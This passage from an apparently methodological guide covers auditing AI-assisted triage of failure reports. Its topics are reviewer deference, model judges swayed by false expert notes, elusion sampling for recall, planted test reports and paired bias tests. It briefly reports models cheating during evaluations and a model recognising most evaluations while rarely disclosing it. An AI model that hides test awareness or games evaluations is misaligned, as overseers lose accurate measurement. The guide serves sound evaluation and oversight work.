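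A reviewer who sees the model correctly reject reports all day starts to feel that checking each one is pointless. After a long run of junk, the reviewer is also more likely to mistake a real report for junk. Someone who approved all 900 closures without reading them would be right 98.9% of the time, so a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model is poor evidence that the reviewers are checking anything.

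If reviewers missed 30% of the ten serious reports that the model wrongly closed, they would lose three. A more accurate model makes serious reports even rarer among the closures, but it will usually reduce the number lost. If it wrongly closed only two serious reports, reviewers could miss both and still lose fewer than three.

Reading a report differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect could be quite different in triage. A report that describes a child in hospital is hard to overlook once somebody reads it. The effect is more plausible for reviewers who skim one-line summaries, because they are scanning for something that stands out.

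### When the second reader is also a model

A second model that checks the first one's verdict can go wrong simply because it knows that verdict, so using a model instead of a human reviewer may not avoid human weaknesses. Related models may also share errors.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could inspect the evidence themselves, for example by running code or querying a database, and software established the right answer. Each judge assessed the work once without a hint, then again with a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how often a false note overturned a correct verdict.

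| Judge | Correct without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Overturned when the note called failed work a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 12% |

The last column is the closest to a downgrade, because it covers cases where the judge correctly found a failure and then withdrew the finding. Opus was the most accurate judge but also the most easily swayed overall, so a team that picks its second reader by accuracy alone may get one that is easily swayed.

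The judges often deferred to the expert even when their own evidence supported the correct verdict. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but still failed the agent in deference to the expert. A panel of models compared the runs with and without the note and attributed most of the two Claude judges' wrong reversals to this kind of deference. Telling such a judge to investigate more thoroughly may not help, since it has already found the answer.

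Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In a further test with Sonnet, notes that asserted a problem had a much larger effect than notes that asked the judge to check for one. Notes attributed to an expert also had about twice the effect of notes attributed to another language model. A pipeline that passes a first verdict to another reviewer should therefore label it as coming from a model and, where possible, rephrase it as a question.

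Brown and colleagues tried the obvious fix with Sonnet, adding a one-line warning that any prior review might be unreliable and an instruction to rely on the evidence. The share of correct verdicts that Sonnet abandoned after seeing a prior review fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of its mistakes that it corrected when the prior review was right also fell, from 30% to 12%. About a third of the helpful corrections across the judges came from better investigation, so the instruction probably prevented some of these as well as some lucky agreement with a correct review.

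Whether the instruction helps depends on which model is usually right when the two would disagree. Suppose they would disagree on 100 reports and the first model is wrong about 25. Without the instruction, the second model corrects 7.5 of those 25 mistakes and spoils 13.5 of the 75 correct verdicts, a net loss of 6. With it, the second model corrects 3 and spoils 3.75, a net loss of less than 1. But if the first model is wrong about 50, the instruction reduces a net gain of 6 to 3.5. At these rates, the instruction does more harm than good once the first model is wrong in more than about 42% of the disagreements. This treats all mistakes as equally serious, and a team that worries more about lost reports would use a different threshold.

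In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, together with notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. When the notes falsely described a missing safety check as present, the share of real flaws that the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. Notes that falsely described an existing check as missing didn't significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

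The models' answers suggest why. An alarm about a missing check led them to look for the check, which they usually found, whereas an assurance gave them a reason to move on. DeepSeek's chat model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao separately asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could detect most of the false assurances, but often didn't check them without being asked.

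The two studies differ on whether false claims of failure or false claims of success are more dangerous. In four of Brown and colleagues' five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts. The exception was a set of software repairs, the dataset closest to the code that Liu and Gao used. The kind of claim may also matter, because a judge can check a claim about a particular line but has nothing specific to check in an expert's overall verdict. Triage teams will have to test false claims in both directions on their own reports.

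An equivalent false assurance in triage would be a note saying that the health assistant handled the dose correctly. The note could accurately report a test that used a decimal point. A second model that accepts it will check the rest of the report but never test the dose with a decimal comma.

Liu and Gao's most successful remedy used a separate request to check each of the tool's claims, then showed the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. In a test on new code, this raised DeepSeek's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's gain was half as large and could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of requests. Rewording assurances as claims to verify initially raised detection by 18 points, but most of that gain disappeared on new examples.

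### Comparing the remedies

The most direct protection against deference is for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the model's. The model's opinion can still help when it comes second. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. However, a person has to triage each report from scratch, so the model saves much less time.

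A team can limit the time this takes by using blind first readings for only some reports. Elastic received about 1,390 reports in six months. Reading a random 10% of them blind, at 45 minutes each, would take about 104 hours, or four hours a week. This sample would show how often the model changes reviewers' decisions, but only the reports in it would be protected from the model's influence. The team could also use blind first readings for every report that would be very serious if true.

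Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's verdict can still change their minds afterward, as the dermatologists did. Forbidding changes would have prevented the 23 cases in which they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but also the 110 in which they corrected a wrong answer. A better rule for triage would let reviewers raise a rating freely after seeing the model's verdict, but require a second person to agree before they lower one. This adds work only when the verdict has led a reviewer to think a report matters less than it first seemed.

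Models benefit less from the same approach. When Liu and Gao had a model assess the code before it saw the notes, it detected flaws despite false assurances only about five points more often. When the second reviewer is also a model, it is simpler to withhold the first verdict entirely and compare the two verdicts after both models have finished, as Nitu does with a pair of AI reviewers.

Reading the original report takes less time than a full blind assessment and lets reviewers catch distortions in the summary. The pipeline can encourage this by opening the report first and putting the verdict one click away, the reverse of what the reviewer saw in the pharmacist's case. But reporters' wording can also mislead reviewers, and long reports in other languages take time to read. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which explanations reduced people's reliance on AI when checking its answer was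 easier than doing the task alone. In triage, this might mean showing the reporter's exact words beside each claim in the model's analysis, so that "no injury reported" appears next to the sentence about the night in hospital.

The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. Reviewers who alternate between reports the model keeps and reports it closes would see serious cases more often, which should counter the rare-target effect. Rotation might also prevent one person from getting used to approving the model's rejections. But a reviewer who knows biology or speaks Portuguese may be more useful staying with the reports that need those skills. Practice could be an easier substitute. In a 2007 follow-up to their baggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice on images with frequent targets and feedback on each answer helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.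 Nobody seems to have tried either approach when triaging failure reports.

Mixing some closed reports into the normal queue without marking them addresses both complacency and rarity. Suppose a team adds 100 randomly chosen closed reports to the 100 that the pipeline kept. About 41 of the 200 will be serious, or one in five, and reviewers can't tell which reports the model closed. This doubles their reading, and it directly recovers only about one of the ten serious reports among the 900 closures.

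The mixing works only if reviewers can't tell what the model's verdict was. A low severity score, a place near the bottom of the list or a label such as "possible duplicate" would reveal it, and the summary could too. The summary of the teacher's letter from Culiacán ended with "Reporter is unsure whether this is serious", which is close to recommending that the report be closed. Reviewers who are meant to judge blind need to read the letter itself.

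## Estimating how many serious reports the pipeline misses

Reviewers who read only the reports a pipeline keeps can measure its precision but not its recall. If they find that 180 of 3,000 kept reports are serious, that figure would be the same whether the pipeline had closed ten serious reports or a thousand. To estimate how many it closed, a team has to have people read a random sample of the closed reports without knowing how the pipeline classified them.

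Lawyers have made similar estimates for years in large lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents, sometimes from a collection of millions, and software picks out the ones worth reading. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) defined the field's terms because lawyers were using the same ones for different things.

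People are bad at estimating how much they have missed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% (described in O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*).

### One quarter in numbers

In a hypothetical quarter, a developer receives 10,000 reports. The pipeline closes 7,000 and keeps 3,000, and reviewers find that 180 of the kept reports are serious. Staff then read a random sample of 400 closed reports and find that four are serious.

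- Elusion rate: 4 ÷ 400 = 1%
- Serious reports missed: 1% × 7,000 = 70
- Recall: 180 ÷ (180 + 70) = 72%

Elusion is the share of closed reports that are serious, while recall is the share of serious reports that the pipeline catches. Most closed reports are junk, so an elusion rate of 1% does not imply a recall of 99%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which elusion is 5% and recall is only 55%.

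The 72% is also very uncertain because it depends on just four serious reports in the sample. If the sample had contained two, the estimate would be 84%, and with six it would be 63%. A standard exact 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is 0.27% to 2.54%, which corresponds to between 19 and 178 missed reports, or a recall of roughly 50% to 90%.

The simpler textbook formula puts the same margin on both sides of the elusion rate, and would give a recall of 57% to 99%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) found that intervals based on this kind of symmetry often fail to contain the true recall. It recommends a method based on the beta-binomial distribution, which allows for more uncertainty on one side than the other.

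Small samples also tend to overstate recall. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 kept and 100 discarded documents averaged 31%. A small sample can easily contain no missed reports. If the developer in the constructed quarter had read only 100 closed reports, it would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing serious and could have announced a recall of 100%. As Webber points out, people who evaluate their own work therefore have a reason to keep their samples small.

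### How many closed reports to read

Reading four times as many reports roughly halves the width of the interval. If staff read 1,600 closed reports and found 16 serious ones, the interval would be about 61% to 82%. At 45 minutes per report, the reading would take 1,200 hours instead of 300, although many complaints about chatbots are probably quicker to read than the security reports that Elastic's engineers handle.

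If a random sample of the closed reports contains no serious ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the elusion rate, the share *p* of closed reports that are serious. The chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Finding none in 400 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the elusion rate is below 0.75%. The pipeline could still have missed as many as 52 serious reports, which would make its recall 77%.

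Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or seven missed reports, requires reading 3,000 reports. Since the developer closed only 7,000, reading about 2,400 would be enough, because a sample that large leaves fewer unread reports that could be serious. But the rule applies only if the sample contains no serious reports. If the pipeline had missed just three, a sample of 2,400 would still include at least one of them 72% of the time.

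Lawyers often choose a sample of about 2,400 for a less convincing reason, which is that it is enough to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case about cooling fans worn around the neck, one side read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents it had discarded and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. This suggests it had missed about 490, with an interval of roughly 60 to 1,780. Two percentage points of the discarded documents would be almost 12,000.

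*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting such margins makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, estimating recall to within five points requires a sample of the whole collection that contains about 385 relevant documents. About 2.5% of reports in the constructed quarter are serious, so the developer would have to read 15,400 reports to find that many, which is more than it received. It can accept a wide interval or combine several quarters, but combining them hides any change between them.

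### Sampling likely losses more heavily

A developer can learn more from the same 400 readings by taking more of them from groups where it expects mistakes. This is called stratified sampling. In another constructed version of the quarter, staff divide the closed reports into three groups:

| Closed reports | Number | Read | Serious | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no attack code | 5,800 | 200 | 1 | 29 |
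| English, with attack code | 400 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| Other languages | 800 | 100 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 7,000 | 400 | 8 | 69 |

Each report that staff read in the first group represents 29 closed reports, each in the second represents 4, and each in the third represents 8. With these weights, the estimate is 69 missed reports. Without them, eight serious reports in 400 would give an estimate of 140, about twice as many, because staff deliberately read a larger share of the groups where mistakes were common.

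Suppose the 180 serious reports that the pipeline kept consist of 150 from the first group, 12 from the second and 18 from the third. Recall is then about 84% for ordinary English reports and 43% for each of the other two groups, a difference that the overall figure of 72% doesn't show. But the figures for small groups are rough. The interval for reports in other languages runs from about 21% to 78%.

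Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software company Relativity, recommend a simple random sample for most lawsuits, and sampling groups separately only where there is a specific reason to expect errors to differ between them. There are such reasons in triage, including uneven performance across languages and the use of a weaker model for sensitive reports.

Dividing closed reports by failure type is harder because the triage model may have mislabelled them. The developer can still use the model's labels to decide which reports to sample, since the weights work as long as every closed report belongs to exactly one group. But it should calculate recall for each failure type from the readers' labels. Otherwise, a report about a decimal comma that the model filed under "user error" would count towards the wrong type.

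The sample should also include reports that the pipeline merged into others and reports rated so low that nobody will get to them. A merged report counts as missed if the planned fix for its group wouldn't solve the problem it describes, or if the group's rating is too low for the harm the report describes.

### Mistakes that an elusion test leaves out

An elusion test of the model's closures misses serious reports that the model kept and a person then rejected. Lawyers disagree about whether elusion tests should sample documents that a person read and rejected. In *Deal Genius*, the court's special master included them, according to the law firm Sidley, but many tests cover only documents that nobody read.

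In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, shows how much reviewers' mistakes can inflate estimated recall. In his hypothetical collection of 5 million documents, people accept 250,000 as relevant, reject 750,000, and leave the other 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall would be 76% if the reviewers had made no mistakes. But samples of the documents they read show that 10% of those they accepted were irrelevant and 40% of those they rejected were relevant, so recall is actually 37%.

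The same problem appeared in a real comparison in 2026, when the law firm Redgrave had 24 reviewers search 45,004 documents with ranking software while a generative AI tool classified the same documents. The reviewers found 64% of the relevant documents and the AI tool found 88%, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. Yet an elusion test had estimated the reviewers' recall at 100%. According to Redgrave, as quoted by ACEDS, a sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant, but reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents that the software showed them.

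In the constructed quarter, reviewers judged 2,820 of the 3,000 kept reports not serious. If a blind reading of 300 of these found three serious ones, the reviewers would have missed about 28 of the 2,820. The recall of the whole process would then be 180 ÷ (180 + 70 + 28), or 65%, instead of 72%. A full check would also include rereading some of the 180 reports judged serious. Judges in two large US cases, about Uber and the price of insulin, have required samples from all three groups.

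The estimate still covers only the reports that reached the developer's own pipeline. It excludes any that another company's model screened out first, as HackerOne's model does for Elastic.

When relevant documents are rare, a random sample of a whole collection may contain too few of them to be useful, as ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* explains. Elusion tests are popular for this reason. A triage team can deal with this scarcity by sampling most heavily from the reports the model closed and adding smaller samples of the reports that people read.

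### When readers disagree

All these estimates assume that the people reading the sample judge it correctly. In an Irish lawsuit, barristers searched 169,000 documents on ten topics, and O'Halloran and colleagues compared elusion tests of those searches with a blind check of both kept and discarded documents. Of the six topics with both results, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five and understated it by 14 points on the other. Two members of the team had developed a rival to the software that did badly, but the choice of reader made a large difference even within the elusion tests. When an independent reader judged the same samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% on one topic and from 89% to 15% on another, but rose from 67% to 93% on a third.

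Readers who know a sample comes from the discarded reports expect to find nothing, which is another reason to mix in kept ones. People also disagree about what counts as serious, as the two reviewers in MIT's pilot did.

Small disagreements between readers matter because the sample contains so few serious reports. Suppose one reader of the 400 closed reports finds four serious ones and another finds six, and they agree on three. Estimated recall is 77% if only those three count as serious and 60% if all seven that either reader identified count. Sampling adds further uncertainty.

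False alarms by readers can distort the estimate just as much. A reader who wrongly calls 1% of harmless reports serious would flag about four in a sample of 400 even if the pipeline had missed none. But readers also overlook serious reports. If they overlook 30%, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did with cancers, finding four serious reports suggests that the sample contained nearly six, and recall would be about 64%.

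Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers first judge the sample blind, then see the original verdicts, reconsider every disagreement and log any changes. This catches careless mistakes, but it favours the original verdicts, because readers who reconsider only their disagreements can only move towards them. It also leaves unchecked the reports on which the readers and the pipeline made the same mistake. For triage, it would be better for two people to read the sample independently and for a third to settle their disagreements and read some of the reports on which they agreed, with none of them seeing the pipeline's verdicts. This more than doubles the reading, so a team with little time could give the second reader only the reports that the first called serious and a random sample of the others.

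Some disagreements will remain because the written definition of "serious" is unclear, so the team can publish recall under both a strict and a broad definition. If the team changes the definition, it should have people reread part of an old sample under the new one before comparing quarters.

### How losses compound

A pipeline can lose many reports even if each step looks reliable. Suppose that, for a rare failure type, translation keeps 95% of the serious reports intact, summarising 95%, merging 90%, the validity check 85% and the severity rating 90%. If the errors are independent, the pipeline keeps

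0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 62%

of them. To keep 90% overall, each of the five steps would have to keep about 98%.

The steps are unlikely to fail independently when one model does all of them. A model that misunderstands slang when translating a report may misunderstand it again when checking for duplicates. The pipeline would keep at most 85% of serious reports, the figure for its worst step, if the losses overlapped completely, and only 55% if they didn't overlap at all.

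Overlap makes the losses systematic, so repeated reports don't make up for them, even if fewer reports are lost overall. If each failure is reported three times, a pipeline that always loses reports of the same 15% of failures misses all of those failures, while one that loses 38% of reports independently misses only about 5%.

One step's output can also make the next step less accurate. Suppose a severity rating step keeps 95% of serious reports that mention the injury and 40% of those that don't. A test on the original reports, which all mention the injury, would show 95% recall. But if the summaries leave out the injury 20% of the time, the severity step will keep only 84% of the serious reports it receives. Multiplying figures from separate tests would overstate how many serious reports the pipeline keeps. A sample of closed reports measures the combined result, whatever the cause. Tracing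 each missed report back through its saved intermediate versions shows where the pipeline lost it.

### How missed reports distort trends

Developers and public databases also use triage results to judge whether AI failures are becoming more common. If recall changes, the trend can be wrong. In this constructed example, each quarter has 10,000 reports, and the model flags 2% of harmless reports by mistake:

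| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious reports | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Serious reports flagged | 360 | 360 |
| Harmless reports flagged | 192 | 188 |
| Share of all reports flagged | 5.52% | 5.48% |
| Serious reports missed | 40 | 240 |

The number of serious failures rises by half and the number missed rises sixfold, but the share of reports flagged stays at about 5.5%. Both increases could easily have the same cause. A new product can produce failures that are new to the triage model, which both adds serious reports and lowers recall.

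A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests corrects for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the second quarter, this gives (5.48% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%), or 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In a test on human preferences between chatbots' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the adapted method reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots.

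The formula's main assumptions are that the human verdicts used to measure the judge's error rates are correct, that recall is higher than the false alarm rate, and that both rates are the same in the reports being corrected as in the reports used to measure them. The share of serious reports can differ between the two sets, which Lee and colleagues consider an advantage over other methods. The serious reports used to measure recall have to come from blind samples that include closed reports, or from planted reports with known answers, because recall measured only on reports the pipeline kept is 100% by definition.

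If the developer corrects the second quarter's figure using the first quarter's recall of 90%, the formula gives 3.95%. Serious failures would appear to have become slightly less common, although they rose by half.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even larger error in a real comparison. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more biology questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded a tie. The shared correction made the comparison worse because the judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model and reporting how much its quality differs between them. In triage,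 the equivalent is measuring the judge separately for each quarter.

When serious reports are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the developer thought the second quarter's rate was 3% instead of 2%, the corrected share would be 4.4% instead of 6%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. With only 94 pairs to measure it on, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 9%. A triage team with the same uncertainty and a flagged share of 5.5% would learn almost nothing from the correction, because subtracting a 9% false alarm rate from 5.5% gives a negative number.

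A developer that can have people read a large blind sample may not need the formula. If they read a random 2,000 of the second quarter's 10,000 reports, they can estimate the share that are serious to within about one percentage point by counting the serious ones. If they instead use those 2,000 readings to measure the model's error rates and correct its verdicts, the margin is about 1.6 points. Lee and colleagues found something similar on the chatbot comparisons, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human verdicts alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

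A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, combines both sources. It starts with the share of serious reports in the human sample and adjusts it slightly if the model flags a larger or smaller share of reports in the whole quarter than in the sample. In the constructed example, this would reduce the margin to about 0.9 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of this kind with the older formula, and Fiedler reports that they were more precise. Lee and colleagues object that the approach goes wrong when the share of serious cases differs between the human sample and the rest. This shouldn't matter if the developer draws a new random sample every quarter, but it rules out reusing an old one.

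If a developer replaces its triage model mid-quarter, it should separately sample the reports closed before and after the change, because the two models may miss different failures.

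## Testing each step with planted and paired reports

A random sample of closed reports shows how many serious ones a pipeline misses, but it takes a lot of reading and turns up few examples of any one failure type. An auditor can learn more about particular weaknesses by choosing which reports to test. Planted reports, whose correct verdicts the auditor already knows, show which failure types the pipeline misses and at which step. Paired tests compare the verdicts on two versions of a report that differ in one feature, such as tone.

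### Building the plants

The best reports to plant are real cases that people have already settled, because invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones. The auditor changes names, dates and other identifying details, then writes down the correct verdict and the facts that must be kept at each step. For the pharmacist's report from Recife, those facts are the decimal comma, the tenfold error and the night in hospital.

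Reusing old cases creates two problems. The duplicate check may correctly merge the planted report with the original, so the auditor has to hide the original from the search. And if the developer has fixed the fault, the validity check will rightly fail to reproduce it. The auditor can run that check on the old version of the reported model, or use confirmed failures that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

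Planting only settled cases also makes a pipeline look better than it is, because a case is settled only if somebody recognised it. If the pipeline always closed reports of a certain type of failure, that type would never appear among the planted reports. Auditors should therefore add cases from public databases, the press and samples of closed reports. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model used to detect cheating during evaluations. The institute tested the model on examples that people had found by hand, but still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

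Planted reports made from real ones are less likely to look like tests. This matters because a model can recognize a test without saying so. In UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Some plants should be false or trivial reports. Otherwise, a pipeline that kept everything would get a perfect score.

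### What 30 plants can show

If a pipeline loses 20% of the reports of some failure type, 30 planted reports of that type will almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that all 30 get through is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. If it loses 5%, all 30 will get through about one time in five (0.95³⁰ = 21%). So if all 30 get through, the test rules out only miss rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence.

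A team could act when it loses three or more of the 30. This would happen 96% of the time if the true miss rate were 20%. It would also happen 19% of the time if the rate were 5%, so some alarms would concern fairly small problems.

Planting 30 reports for each of ten failure types adds 300, or about 3% of the queue in a quarter with 10,000 reports. Planting 30 for every combination of ten types and five languages would add 1,500. Spreading each type's 30 reports over the five languages keeps the total at 300, with 60 per language. The auditor would then notice a general weakness in Portuguese or in handling numbers, but could miss one that appears only when the two occur together, as in the pharmacist's report.

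This constructed table follows 30 planted reports about misread numbers through a pipeline. A step loses a report if it removes a fact needed for the correct verdict or gives a wrong verdict.

| Step | Plants that arrive intact | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and summary | 30 | 9 |
| Merging | 21 | 2 |
| Validity check | 19 | 1 |
| Severity rating | 18 | 3 |
| Human review | 15 | 1 |

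Translation and summary lose the most planted reports, but the later steps had an easier test because they received only the plants that survived the earlier steps. To test a later step on its own, the auditor can give it all 30 plants with careful human translations and summaries. If the severity rating is still wrong for many of them, better translation won't be enough.

Human review also needs its own planted reports. Some should include a wrong recommendation from the triage model, because reviewers who see only ones that the model judged correctly never have to overrule it.

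The auditor has to keep a private list of the planted reports. Somebody must remove these reports before they reach the engineers, the regulator or the published statistics. The people who write the triage prompt shouldn't see them, because they could tune the prompt to those cases.

### Lessons from airport security

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of guns and other weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices the weapon, then reveals that it was a test.

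Scores on planted images predict how well people find real objects. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, and compares the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images, so finding 90% of planted images doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

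Scores on the planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had got used to the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The researchers recommend replacing more if scores approach 90%, starting with the easiest. A triage team has the same reason to retire old planted reports, especially if they could end up in a model's training data or prompt examples.

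Some planted images also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 34% of planted images as technically flawed or unrealistic. One showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such images could teach screeners to look for oddities instead of weapons, but the measured effect seems small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, estimates that removing badly aligned images would raise the airport's miss rate for planted threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

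Planting can make people better at finding rare targets, but perhaps only the kinds that were planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. When every planted trial contained the same letter, students found that letter more often in the ordinary trials but got no better at finding the other. Triage reviewers read reports instead of scanning shapes, so the benefit may extend to kinds of report that weren't planted. Still, a team that plants only reports about malware shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing reports of misread doses.

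Planted reports could also falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that an alarming report isn't a plant could stop taking it seriously. Waiting until the end of the week to tell reviewers which reports were planted avoids this, although immediate feedback probably teaches them more.

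Planted reports are also a poor way to rank individual reviewers. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images for a score reliable enough to give a first impression, and 159 to 324 for a score that could justify consequences such as compulsory training. If ten reviewers split 300 planted reports evenly, each sees at most 30, which is too few for either purpose by those figures.

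### Changing one feature at a time

Paired tests have to run on a copy of the pipeline, because the duplicate check in the live queue would probably merge the two versions of each report. The auditor should start a new conversation for each version so that the model can't compare them.

**The named developer.** The auditor changes only the name of the company and its product, which can shift the model's judgment in either direction. *Value Leakage* (2026) attached different company names to the same post and asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the name was Google, its own developer, while GPT-5.5's estimate didn't change when the name was OpenAI. The auditor can also remove the name. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends running an evaluation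 with and without the source, after a study found that models judged identical texts differently depending on the stated author.

When paired reports differ only in language, native speakers should write or check both versions and confirm that they sound equally serious. Without this check, the auditor might blame the triage model for a difference caused by a milder translation. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compares models on machine-translated rulings and warns that words conveying severity may not have the same force in each language.

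Emotional tone can have a very large effect on a model's judgment. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how well eight typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, and seven ordinary language models chose the better of two answers. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models had a similar bias. But the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to prefer the other answer.

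Medical researchers have found a way to check for this. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians and five older language models gave advice on patients' cases, some of which the researchers had rewritten with a different tone or gender. The researchers then looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same advice before and after the change. GPT-4o's accuracy on these cases still fell by 3.6 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13. A triage auditor could similarly have different people rate each version of a report, and drop any pair whose ratings differ.

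**The reporter's fluency.** *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) uses simple software to create faulty versions of a text by changing spelling and punctuation, but never adding, removing or reordering content words. The method is easy to copy, but the software must leave numbers unchanged, because the whole failure in the pharmacist's report is a comma in a number.

**Quoting or describing the harmful output.** *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) explains that language software has long had trouble distinguishing people who use harmful words from people who mention them. Quoting the output can therefore lead to a refusal, while describing it can make the failure sound milder. This pair is the hardest to make fair because the description has to contain every fact that matters. "The assistant threatened to abduct a boy outside his school on Friday" is detailed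 enough, but "the assistant wrote something threatening" is not.

Other features of a report may matter as much. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), irrelevant signs of authority changed 5.8% of models' decisions and demographic details changed 2.2%. An auditor could vary the reporter's job title between paired reports if the title has no bearing on the evidence.

The pairs should include both serious and harmless reports. Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models penalised answers with invented citations. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised a typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, but adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. Similarly, a triage model that distrusts angry reporters would look more accurate than it is if it were tested only on false reports.

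A neutral change is a useful control. Lukassen and colleagues added notes such as "refugee" to answers. The decision models changed no more verdicts than they did with the neutral note "software engineer", so any effect came from adding a note, not from its content.

### McNemar's test on 300 pairs

In a constructed test of tone, an auditor takes 300 serious reports and writes an angry version (A) and a calm version (B) of each. The pipeline gives these verdicts:

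| | B kept | B downgraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept | 238 | 8 | 246 |
| A downgraded | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 262 | 38 | 300 |

In 268 pairs, the verdict is the same for both versions. If tone made no difference, the other 32 should split about evenly between A and B. Instead, the pipeline downgraded only the angry version in 24 pairs and only the calm version in 8. McNemar's test measures how uneven this split is:

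(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 256 ÷ 32 = 8.0

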